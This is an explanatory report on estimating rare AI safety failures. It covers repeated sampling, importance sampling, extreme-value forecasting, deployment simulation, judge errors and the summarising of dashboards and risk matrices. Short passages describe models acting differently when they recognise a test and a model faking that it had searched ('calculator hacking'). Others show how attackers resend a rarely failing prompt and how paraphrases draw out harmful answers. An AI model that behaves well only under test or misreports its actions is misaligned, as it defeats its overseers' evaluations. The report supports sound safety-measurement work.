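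Kaur argues that a test with no failures is still informative if the failure in question is common enough. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, multiplies the odds that a model fails 0.5% of the time rather than 1% by almost 14. It multiplies the odds of a 0.05% failure rate rather than 0.1% by only 1.3. For failures rarer than about one in 72,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not double the odds that the true rate is half as high. Kaur concludes that developers should look for other kinds of evidence about failures this rare instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

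The developer could first release the model to 1% of users. A month of 200,000 sessions without a failure would lower the bound to 0.0015%, or 300 failures a month at full scale. That is much lower than 20,000, but still 50 times the number of failures in month B. Real users would also bear the risk while the developer collected the data.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Many safety tests ask a model each question only once, although a chatbot normally chooses its words partly at random, so its answers vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing a scam email, without using tricks to get around the models' safety training. They first took one "greedy" answer to each request, in which the model always picks the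 most likely next word. Then they drew 10,000 random answers to each request and had an AI judge look for harmful ones.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling each request repeatedly also changed which model looked safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 samples per request it answered more. A committee comparing single answers could therefore have picked the model that answered more requests harmfully under repeated sampling.

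One harmful answer in 10,000 is a strict standard, and these are small models that anyone can download, not the ones that large developers now sell. Someone who asks once would usually still get a refusal. The second column matters more when thousands of people ask a service similar questions, or when one person keeps pressing "regenerate".

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Estimated failure rates were near zero after a few samples and stabilized only after a moderate number. Even at the lowest randomness setting, about 5.5% of answers failed.

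Small changes in wording can matter even more than repetition. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of nearly every request. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. A test set with only the original wording would have shown no harmful answers to that question.

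### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to 313 requests means generating more than 3 million answers per model. Angell and colleagues cut this cost with importance sampling, an established statistical method for rare events. Instead of sampling from the model itself, they sample from an altered version that produces harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration:

estimated probability = (1/*k*) × Σ [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

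The sum runs over *k* sampled answers. For each answer *x*, *p*(*x*) is the probability that the real model would give it, *q*(*x*) is the probability that the altered version would, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not.

Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered version gives the same answer half the time. Each harmful answer sampled from the altered version then counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 samples, about 250 will be harmful. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the real model's rate. Sampling the real model 500 times would have produced no harmful answers 95% of the time.

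In the experiments, this approach matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Brute-force sampling cannot check the lowest estimates, because 10,000 samples are too few to measure a probability of one in a million. The method also requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that define it), so outside testers usually cannot use it on a commercial model. If the altered version hardly ever produces a kind of harmful answer that the real model sometimes gives, the estimate will usually be too low, and the tester will not be able to tell from the sample.

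The same correction works when choosing which records people should read. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It samples posts that look risky more often, then gives those posts proportionally less weight, so the estimate still represents everything users saw.

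In month B there were 146 failures at S3 or S4. If reviewers had time for only 5,000 sessions and chose them at random, they would have about a 96% chance of finding none. If a risk score that takes little compute placed all 146 in the riskiest 1% of sessions, reviewers could instead read 4,000 of those 200,000 sessions and 1,000 of the rest. They would find about three serious failures. Because they read one in 50 of the riskiest sessions, each failure found there would represent 50, giving an estimate of 150.

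That estimate depends heavily on the score. If reviewers find no failures in a sample of 1,000 from the other 19.8 million sessions, the failure rate there could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 59,000 failures. Even with a perfect score, reviewers would have only an 11% chance of reading any of the six S4 cases, so this method can measure S3 failures but can't replace looking for S4 failures directly.

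### Extreme-value forecasting

Engineers use extreme-value theory to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied the theory to AI models. For each test question, they estimated the probability that the model would respond in an undesired way, even if it had not yet done so. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities rose as the number of questions grew.

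The calculation converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). In theory, the highest scores fall on a roughly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of questions expected after launch.

Suppose the worst question in 100 has a one in 10⁶ chance of a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, it will be about 2.7 for the worst question in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. That last question would get a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the worst of the original 1,000.

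Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this mainly on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using as few as 100 questions, they forecast the risk from the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the questions. But the average miss was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, because this took much less computation than sampling and judging full answers.

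Angell and colleagues fill that gap with estimates for any harmful answer. However, they tested their forecasts over only a little more than a doubling, predicting the worst risk in 70% of their paraphrases from the other 30%. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of up to 1,000. Going from 3,000 tests to 20 million sessions would be a factor of almost 7,000, which is further than either team checked.

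The method also depends on the test questions coming from the same source as the real ones. If users start asking new kinds of questions after launch, the extrapolated line may no longer predict the failure rate accurately.

### Deployment simulation

OpenAI has tried to make test questions resemble real ones by reusing real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations with an earlier model, remove details that identify the user, delete the model's last reply and have the new model write a replacement. AI graders then count how often the new replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After launch, the team runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the results.

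OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 92% of the time about whether the rate would rise or fall, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. The median error in the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5.

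The simulation's results were weaker against a simple baseline that assumes each rate will be the same as last time. For GPT-5.4, it beat this baseline in 11 of 20 categories but did no better on the average score the team had chosen in advance. It beat the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, which are the ones a launch committee most needs to know about.

Williams and colleagues' worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can probably reduce.

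Models seem less likely to recognise that they are being tested in simulated conversations than in ordinary tests. This matters because if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, any number of clean results can be misleading. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify records as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of each traditional test set as tests, but only about 5% of both real and simulated conversations.

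OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The S4 failures of month B were much rarer, at one in 3.3 million sessions. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. The main study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agents, and it replayed only one reply at a time.

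OpenAI has since extended the method to agents, using another model to simulate the files and network services they would use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is useful for comparing the two models, but by the rule of three, a kind of failure that never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks could still occur as often as once in every 18,000. A week after publishing the card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

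Outsiders can run a less accurate version of this method using public conversations. Replacing private conversations with 100,000 public ones from WildChat raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Old conversations, public or private, will not help much with failures that depend on abilities the old model lacked.

### Sequential estimation for closed models

Importance sampling requires a model's weights, but an outside tester often can only send prompts and read replies. RARETRAP, a method from Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, works under that restriction. It reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones:

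P(severe) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(severe, given the last step)

The team applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate how often a reply would run to at least 6,000 tokens (word fragments). They sent 1,000 random prompts and kept the 10% with the longest replies, which started at 492 tokens. They then varied those prompts, kept only variations whose replies were at least that long, and again took the 10% with the longest replies. Doing this twice raised the cutoff to 1,022 tokens and then to 2,243. In the final group, about 23% of replies reached 6,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23, or about one in 4,300.

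This took 3,700 replies. With the same effort, random sampling would have found fewer than one reply of that length on average. In four cases where the team could compare the method with random sampling, its averaged estimates agreed with the random sampling results, but the team did not check much smaller probabilities.

So far Eshra and colleagues have tested their method only on excessively long and repetitive replies, which mainly waste computing power. Length suits the method because a reply passes 2,000 tokens on the way to 6,000. An agent that breaks into another company's systems may not pass through milder versions of the same act. A developer could instead use the steps in a path to harm that its staff have already described, but this would again miss paths they have not thought of.

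The prompts are also nothing like those in real use, because a random process assembles them from word fragments using a second model. Replacing that second model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The team therefore presents the figures as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often users will encounter the problem.

### When the judge is wrong

All of these methods require classifying each answer as a failure or not, and at this scale an AI judge usually does this. Suppose a judge catches every real S4 failure and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless sessions. In month B, it would produce 20,000 false flags alongside the six real failures. Checking them at five minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours.

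Dobi and colleagues give the general formula. If *θ* is the true failure rate, *r* the share of real failures that the judge catches and *f* the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, then:

measured rate = *r* × *θ* + *f* × (1 − *θ*)

When failures are rare, the second term dominates. Even at a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that about half the flags are false. Staff who know *r* and *f* can solve the equation for the true rate:

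*θ* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Pinterest's staff apply this correction when *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. It cannot produce a usable count of S4 failures in month B. If people check 10,000 harmless sessions and find ten false flags, the 95% confidence interval for *f* runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, or 10,000 to 37,000 false flags a month. That range is too wide to detect six real events. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable if the judge is poor at telling failures from harmless cases, because *r* − *f* is then close to zero.

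Missed failures are a bigger threat to a clean result than false alarms. If a judge catches only one real failure in five, no flags in 3,000 tests gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%. Staff can make that adjustment only if they know what share of failures the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), about AI judges of customer transaction agents, argues that a judge's report of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without separate evidence from people.

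False flags could in principle explain the results of repeated sampling too. If the judge in Angell and colleagues' experiment had wrongly flagged 0.1% of answers, each request would have had about ten false flags in 10,000 answers, and nearly every request would have counted as harmful for every model. But Olmo-3-7B had no flags for 82% of requests, so the judge's false-flag rate must usually have been far lower, at least on Olmo's answers.

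People need to read the cases flagged as S4 failures. A second judge can reduce the number they have to read. If it wrongly confirms 1% of the 20,000 false flags, only 200 of those remain. This works only if the two judges make different mistakes. Staff should also occasionally insert known failures to check whether the second judge rejects them.

### Correlated failures and deliberate attacks

The rule of three applies only to independent tests, but test designers often write many versions of the same scenario. If the 3,000 tests are 300 scenarios with ten versions each, a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the other nine safely too. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions and *ρ* measures how similar their results are, from 0 to 1. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 3,000 tests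 provide about as much information as 545 independent ones. The upper bound rises to 0.55%, or 110,000 failures a month. If the model recognises all 3,000 as tests and behaves differently because of that, they may provide little more information than a single test.

Failures after launch can also cluster, because one faulty update or one trick shared online affects many sessions at once. An average of six S4 failures a month could mean about six every month, or 72 in one month and none in the other eleven. In the second case, a developer could watch for several months and see no S4 failures. Because the average doesn't show how bad the worst month is, some risk managers prefer measures such as expected shortfall, the average loss within a stated worst fraction of outcomes.

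Attackers break the assumptions more fundamentally because they look for a prompt that causes a failure and then use it repeatedly. Someone who finds a request with a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer can send it 10,000 times and have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The failure rate among ordinary users is a poor guide to this kind of risk. It is more useful to know how hard skilled people tried to cause the failure and whether they succeeded.

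Kaur shows how informative such an attempt can be. Suppose a team of testers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. Raising the odds as much with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean results, if an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%. But if the team would also break a safe model 90% of the time, failing to break a model would not change the odds. These percentages are illustrative, and a real team would have to estimate its own by attacking models whose weaknesses it already knows.

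### What to print

A launch committee needs the estimate, the upper bound, the exposure and the main assumptions together. For the two-month example, with the ten-version test design left out for simplicity, the entries might look like this:

| | Before launch | Month B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of S4 failures | None seen in tests | 6 a month |
| 95% upper bound | 0.1%, or 20,000 a month at expected use | 12 a month at the same use |
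| Exposure | 3,000 tests | 20 million sessions, all monitored |
| Assumptions | Tests are independent and resemble real use, and the judge misses nothing | Reviewers found every failure, failures are independent and use stays the same |

The estimate should be written as "0 of 3,000", not "0%", because 0% looks the same after 30 tests as after 3 million. If staff know that an assumption is false, they should change the upper bound on the failure rate, not just mention the problem underneath. For example, if the judge catches only half of all failures, the bound should be doubled.

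A summary report should put an estimate from importance sampling, forecasting or simulation on a separate line, with the name of the method and the rarest failure it has been checked against. If the estimate extrapolates from 3,000 tests to 20 million sessions, the report should state that factor of almost 7,000. For deliberate misuse, staff can instead report how many testers attacked the model, how many hours they spent, what access they had and the worst thing they made the model do.

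## Combining indicators into one status

A dashboard can list every indicator correctly and still mislead a director who reads only the overall status at the top. Staff produce that status with a roll-up rule, a fixed way of combining several indicators into one.

Suppose the developer in the two-month example has a separate indicator for each severity level. The S4 indicator is green for up to two failures a month, amber for three or four, and red for five or more. The S3 indicator is green for up to 120 failures and amber for up to 200. All four severity indicators are green in month A. In month B, S1 and S2 stay green, S3 turns amber and S4 turns red. The developer also has six indicators on other subjects, such as privacy complaints, all green in both months.

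### Five roll-up rules

| Roll-up rule | Month A | Month B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ten colours (green 0, amber 1, red 2; overall amber from 0.5) | 0, green | 0.3, green |
| Count of reds (two make the overall status amber, three make it red) | 0, green | 1, green |
| Worst indicator | green | red |
| Veto by any S4 failure | red | red |
| Severity-weighted sum (weights 1, 10, 100 and 1,000) | 51,000 | 55,000 |

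The mean stays green in month B because it averages one amber and one red over ten indicators. With only the four severity indicators, the mean would be 0.75 and the status would be amber. A team can therefore improve its overall status by adding indicators that are always green.

Extra green indicators do not affect a count of reds, but every red counts equally. A red for overdue staff training would count as much as a red for S4 failures. S4 failures could also rise from six to 600 without changing the overall status, as long as no other indicator turned red.

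Under the worst-indicator rule, the overall status is the worst single status. It is the only rule in the table whose overall status changes from green to red between the two months. Its weakness is that the overall status would be the same if all ten indicators were red.

If any S4 failure vetoes a green or yellow status, both months are red, and the status cannot show that month B was worse. A veto suits a single decision better than a monthly status. For example, a launch committee could block a launch after any S4 failure in testing until someone has explained the failure.

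### Severity weights

A severity-weighted sum multiplies the number of failures at each level by a weight and adds the results:

score = *w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + *w*₃*n*₃ + *w*₄*n*₄

With weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the score rises 8% between the two months, from 51,000 to 55,000. If S4 failures get a weight of 10,000 instead, it rises 82%, from 60,000 to 109,000. If every failure counts as 1, the score is the total the board first saw, which fell 14%. Depending on the weights, the board could therefore conclude that safety improved, slipped a little or got much worse.

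With the other weights unchanged, the score rises only if an S4 failure has a weight above 200, which is twice the weight of an S3 failure. Most people would probably agree that it should, but they might disagree about whether 1,000 is enough. On the invented scale for agents, S1 includes opening a folder that the task did not call for, and S4 includes breaking into another organisation's systems. A weight of 1,000 means accepting one more break-in in exchange for 1,000 fewer wrongly opened folders. Decision makers should say whether they accept that trade, described in those words, before they see any data, because staff who set the weights afterwards can pick ones that produce the trend they want.

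Larger weights also make the score less stable. If S4 failures average one a month and each adds 10,000 to the score, a month with no S4 failures might score about 50,000 and a month with two about 70,000. A board could see a 40% rise that is due to chance alone. A veto is the extreme case because it works like an infinite weight.

No weight solves both problems, but staff can calculate the score with two or three defensible sets of weights. If the trend has the same direction each time, the score is a fair summary. If the direction depends on the weights, as it does here, the board needs the four counts.

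### Exceedance curves

An exceedance curve shows in advance whether the weights will matter. It plots how often harm reaches or exceeds each level. Insurers and engineers use such curves for floods and earthquakes, where small events are common and the rare large ones do most of the damage. The two months give these points:

| Failures per month at this level or worse | Month A | Month B |
|---|---|---|
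| S1 | 22,101 | 18,946 |
| S2 | 2,101 | 1,946 |
| S3 | 101 | 146 |
| S4 | 1 | 6 |

Month B's curve starts below month A's and crosses it between S2 and S3, so which month has the higher weighted score depends on the weights. If month B's curve were higher at every level, its score would be higher under any weights that increase with severity.

The vertical axis needs a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the number by ten, or the S4 points will look like zero. Staff can draw the company's limits, such as at most two S4 failures a month, on the same chart so readers can see where the curve exceeds them.

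The chart is least reliable at its severe end. Month A's last point depends on a single failure, and neither curve covers harm worse than the developer has seen. Severity levels also give each curve only four points. A smoother curve would need a measured quantity on the horizontal axis, such as money lost or people affected, which reviewers often will not know.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

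Banks have long reduced curves like this to a single number. Value-at-risk at a confidence level α, such as 99%, is the smallest loss *x* that the actual loss *L* stays within at least that often:

VaR(α) = smallest *x* for which P(*L* ≤ *x*) ≥ α

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the remaining worst share of outcomes:

ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(*u*) d*u*, from *u* = α to *u* = 1

Suppose a system has 1,000 equally likely outcomes, of which 980 cause no loss and 20 cause a loss of 10 each. In a second system, 980 outcomes also cause no loss, but ten cause a loss of 10 each and ten cause a loss of 1,000 each. Both systems have a 99% value-at-risk of 10, because at least 99% of outcomes in each cause a loss of 10 or less. The expected shortfall, which is the average loss across the worst 1% of outcomes, is 10 for the first system and 1,000 for the second.

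The ordinary average cost also differs between the two systems, at 0.2 and 10.1. But a system that costs 10.1 every time would have the same average as the second system and be much easier to plan for. Its expected shortfall would be only 10.1.

A bank whose capital depended on value-at-risk could exchange the first set of outcomes for the second without having to hold more capital. According to BIS's *Revised market risk framework* (2017), weaknesses in the old rules left banks with far too little capital for their trading risks before the 2008 financial crisis. Central Banking's *Basel Committee proposes scrapping VAR* reports that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, proposed replacing value-at-risk with expected shortfall in May 2012. The Basel Committee (2016) adopted expected shortfall for the stated purpose of "prudent capture of 'tail risk'".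 JPMorgan changed its value-at-risk model during the London Whale trades.

*In-depth introduction*, an explainer on Risk.net, notes that regulators wanted to keep value-at-risk for back-testing, which compares a bank's past forecasts with what happened. A 99% value-at-risk is easy to check because losses should exceed it on about one day in 100. To check an expected shortfall, the bank also needs to know how large the losses were on those days, and it takes years to collect enough examples.

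This problem is harder for AI developers. In the two-month example, fewer than 1% of sessions fail, so the 99% value-at-risk of a session is zero in both months. The worst 1% is 200,000 sessions, which includes every failure and about 180,000 sessions without one. With the first set of severity weights, the 99% expected shortfall rises from 0.255 to 0.275 per session. This is an 8% increase, the same as for the weighted sum, because both figures come from the same total.

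To focus on severe failures, the developer would have to look at a much smaller share of sessions, such as the worst one in a million. That is 20 sessions a month, and their average rises from 145 to 370. This is a clearer warning, but it depends on so few sessions and on the disputed weights. It also assumes that monitoring caught every S4 failure. Counting one missed S4 failure in month A would have raised that month's average by 45.

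Sessions may not be the right unit either, because failures can cluster. The developer could treat each month as a single outcome, but it would need 100 months of data before the worst 1% contained one month. Expected shortfall is more useful with a simulation or an expert model that can generate thousands of possible years, provided the report states where the losses came from.

### Composite safety grades for AI

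Public grades for AI systems also have to combine results, and the best-known ones mostly average them. AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers twelve hazards, ranging from indiscriminate weapons to unqualified financial advice. *AILuminate* (2025) says the single overall grade is for nontechnical people with yes-or-no questions such as "Should I release this system?"

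The grade depends on the percentage of all responses that violate the benchmark's rules. Each violation counts the same, whatever the hazard and however bad the response. A system with at most 0.1% violations gets "Excellent". Otherwise, its rate is divided by that of a reference, which is the worse of the two best-scoring small open models:

| Grade | Violations compared with the reference |
|---|---|
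| Very Good | At most half as many |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times as many |
| Fair | From one and a half to three times as many |
| Poor | At least three times as many |

The official test has 12,000 private prompts, according to MLCommons. Suppose they are spread evenly over the hazards and the reference fails 1% of the prompts for each hazard. A system with 60 violations would then be rated "Very Good", even if all 60 were answers that helped someone build a weapon. It would have failed 6% of the weapons prompts, six times the reference's rate.

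AILuminate addresses this by also grading each hazard separately, so this system would get "Poor" for weapons. A buyer who asked only for the overall grade would not see that. Possible improvements listed in the paper include grading each response on a scale instead of judging it yes or no.

The grades also have wide error margins, which can span more than one grade. Most grades are relative to reference models, so a system's grade can fall when those models improve, even if the system has not changed. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good grade does not mean a system is free of risk. Twelve of the 15 systems on that page, mostly models from 2024, got "Good" or "Very Good", so the overall grade does little to distinguish them.

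The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded each domain, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0).

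That C+ covers a range from B+ for information sharing to D+ for existential safety, the domain concerned with preventing AI from causing a global catastrophe. If each company's overall grade were its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. This would make the industry's weakest area easy to see, but it would also give the same grade to Meta, which scored 1.32 overall, and Mistral, which scored 0.33. The average is therefore more useful for comparing companies, and the lowest grade for judging whether any of them is prepared for the worst outcomes.

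The 2026 index added an indicator for how companies handle major safety incidents, one of nine in the domain of current harms. If all indicators in a domain and all six domains had equal weight, dropping from an A to an F on incidents would lower a company's overall score by 0.07, compared with the 0.3 gap between a B and a B−. The experts can give incidents more weight, but they do not publish their individual grades, so readers cannot tell whether anyone did. Readers also cannot tell whether an average of C means that all seven experts agreed or that some gave an A and others an F.

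### The nuclear action matrix

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversaw the Davis-Besse plant, combines results without averaging them. It gives each inspection finding and performance indicator a colour: green for very low safety significance, white for low, yellow for moderate and red for high. A table called the action matrix then assigns each reactor to a column. This is a simplified version of the rules in NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026):

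| Column | What puts a reactor there | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results, or white findings that the operator identified itself | Routine inspections |
| 2 | Any other white result | An additional inspection of causes and repairs |
| 3 | One yellow | A broader inspection, and the NRC's regional head meets senior managers |
| 4 | Two or more yellows, or one red | An in-depth inspection that includes safety culture, and a meeting with the commissioners, normally within six months |
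| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | An order to shut down |

No number of green results can cancel a red one. The matrix also sets the response in advance, so managers know from the column both how bad things are and what happens next. NRC staff can depart from the matrix, but the agency's top executive must approve each departure and inform the commissioners.

A finding counts against a reactor until inspectors are satisfied that the operator has dealt with it, so a better quarter alone cannot move the reactor out of its column. If an indicator returns to green before that inspection is complete, the NRC opens a substitute finding of the old colour. Under the same rule, the AI developer's red status from month B would remain in month C, even if S4 failures fell back to one, until someone had found out why there had been six.

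The matrix also used to add up milder results, so three white results in the same area of performance put a reactor in column 3. NRC staff proposed dropping this rule in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), arguing that the response to each white result should match its low significance. They noted that no reactor had reached column 3 this way since 2015, but acknowledged that without the rule, a reactor with persistent problems might stay in column 2 too long.

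Two commissioners voted against the change. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, argued that three white findings in one area suggest declining performance, and that a rule nobody has triggered may be working as intended. Marzano, in *Commissioner Marzano’s comments on SECY-25-0045*, thought the decision was premature because the NRC was about to stop counting white findings that operators identified themselves. With fewer white findings counted, three might be a stronger sign of trouble. The commission approved both changes in January 2026, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

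The staff's own paper contains some evidence for Crowell's side. It cites an NRC review of plants where many findings shared a theme, such as human error. These plants were at least twice as likely as others to drop out of column 1 within a year, and nearly twice as likely to have an event that could have led to an accident. The review covered themes rather than white findings, so it does not settle the dispute, but it suggests that minor problems are more informative together than separately.

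A dashboard could use the worst indicator as its overall status and also turn red when three indicators on the same path to harm are amber. AI developers have a reason to include the second rule. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff dealt separately with three warnings that together showed a pattern.

### The problem of permanent red

Critics of worst-indicator rules object that a large organisation always has a problem somewhere, so the overall status will always be red and people will stop looking at it. This can happen. If a dashboard has 20 independent indicators and each turns red by chance in 5% of months, at least one will be red in 64% of months.

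The remedy is to make red harder to reach as the number of indicators grows. If S4 failures happen on average once a month, the limit of five in the example turns the indicator red by chance in 0.4% of months. Twenty indicators, each with that same 0.4% chance, would turn the overall status red by chance in about 7% of months, or less than once a year.

But stricter limits delay the warning. If the underlying rate of S4 failures tripled to three a month, the indicator would be red in only 18% of months and amber or red in 58%. Amber therefore has to lead to some action too, as a white result does at the NRC.

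Nuclear oversight shows that combining indicators without averaging them doesn't have to turn every status red. For 2025, the NRC (2026) placed 90 of 95 reactors in column 1, five in column 2 and none in the worse columns. These ratings warrant some caution, because a regulator will probably find fewer problems if it inspects less. The NRC has since approved a reduced inspection programme, so better ratings in later years might not mean that reactors are safer.

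The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group critical of the NRC, found that nearly 20% of operating reactors had spent at least four of the previous ten years in the matrix's poorer columns, which it called the "penalty box". It blamed the NRC for being too slow to get problems fixed. It did not conclude that those reactors should have had a better rating in the matrix.

The same distinction applies to an AI company whose dashboard has been red for six months. If the limit is so low that the indicator exceeds it by chance alone, staff should raise it and show the old limit beside the new one. If the risk really is above what the company said it would accept, the colour is right, and the board has to pay for a fix, restrict the system or openly accept more risk. To make that choice, directors need to know which indicator is red, how long it has been red and who is responsible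 for it. This fits on one line, such as "Red: S4 failures, second month, cause unknown, head of agent platform".

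## Colours, risk matrices and charts: what they do to judgment

Suppose the developer in the two-month example runs two products and can make only one of two fixes. The first would cut S4 failures in one product from five a month to four and turn its indicator from red to amber. The second would cut them in the other product from 12 a month to six, but its indicator would stay red. Only the first fix would change a colour on the safety dashboard, even though the second would prevent six times as many severe failures.

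### Crossing a colour boundary

Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023) tested whether colour affects people's judgment when they use risk matrices, which are tables that sort risks into coloured cells by likelihood and severity. In two randomised studies, participants chose between ways of reducing a risk or stated what they would pay for a reduction. Some preferred a reduction that moved the risk into a different colour even when it had no advantage over the alternative. The blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation* quotes the paper's conclusions at length.

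The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the effect did not appear consistently when they looked at different levels of impact separately. *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge research centre behind the studies, reports that highly numerate people were the most likely to show the bias. Board members who are good with numbers may therefore have no protection against it.

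Replacing red with another colour probably wouldn't help, since the problem seems to come from the boundary. Evidence that red by itself affects people is mixed. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a 2026 review, covers a well-known group of experiments in which people briefly saw red before a test. Of the 50 results from that group, 28 showed no effect.

A colour's darkness may matter more. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (2025) follows up an experiment in which people underestimated wildfire danger when a map used transparency to show risk levels. The paper reports evidence that people take darker colours to mean higher risk. Designers often use pale grey for missing data, so a dashboard that shows unmonitored sessions in pale grey could make them look safe.

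### Why a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order

Risk matrices have a problem that no choice of colours can remove. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. The matrix below, for an invented company, shows how:

| Failures per month | Under $10,000 each | $10,000 to $100,000 each | $100,000 or more each |
|---|---|---|---|
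| 10 or more | amber | red | red |
| 1 to 10 | green | amber | red |
| Less than 1 | green | green | amber |

A failure that happens 12 times a month and costs $12,000 each time is rated red, with an expected cost of $144,000 a month. A tail failure that happens once every two months and costs $10 million is rated amber, although its expected cost is $5 million a month, about 35 times as much.

The open-ended top category makes this example extreme, but the same thing happens along any edge between two colours. In the middle column, ten failures a month at $10,000 each are red and cost $100,000, while nine at $90,000 each are amber and cost $810,000. This happens because the edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, while a line joining equal risks slopes. If risk is frequency multiplied by cost, a rarer failure has to cost more to be equally risky. The sloping line crosses the edge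 between the colours, so some larger risks fall on the side with the milder colour.

Cox therefore asked only that every risk in the top category be larger than every risk in the bottom one (quoted in the blog Eight to Late, 2009). This means a red cell can never share an edge with a green cell, because the same reversal would then occur between them. The invented matrix passes this test, since all its red risks cost at least $100,000 a month and all its green ones cost less. But it passes only because amber cells separate the two, and an amber risk can cost anything from almost nothing to many millions.

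The errors are worst when frequent failures are mild and rare ones are severe, as in the two-month example. A two-by-two matrix shows why. Both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. Failures low on both scales are green, and those high on one and low on the other are amber. If the likelihood and severity of every failure add up to 0.75, a failure with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is green, with a risk (likelihood times severity) of 0.14. One with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is amber, with a risk of only 0.035. Every green failure has a risk above 0.125 and no amber failure does, so the matrix ranks every pair of green and amber failures in the wrong order, whereas random guessing would get half of them right.

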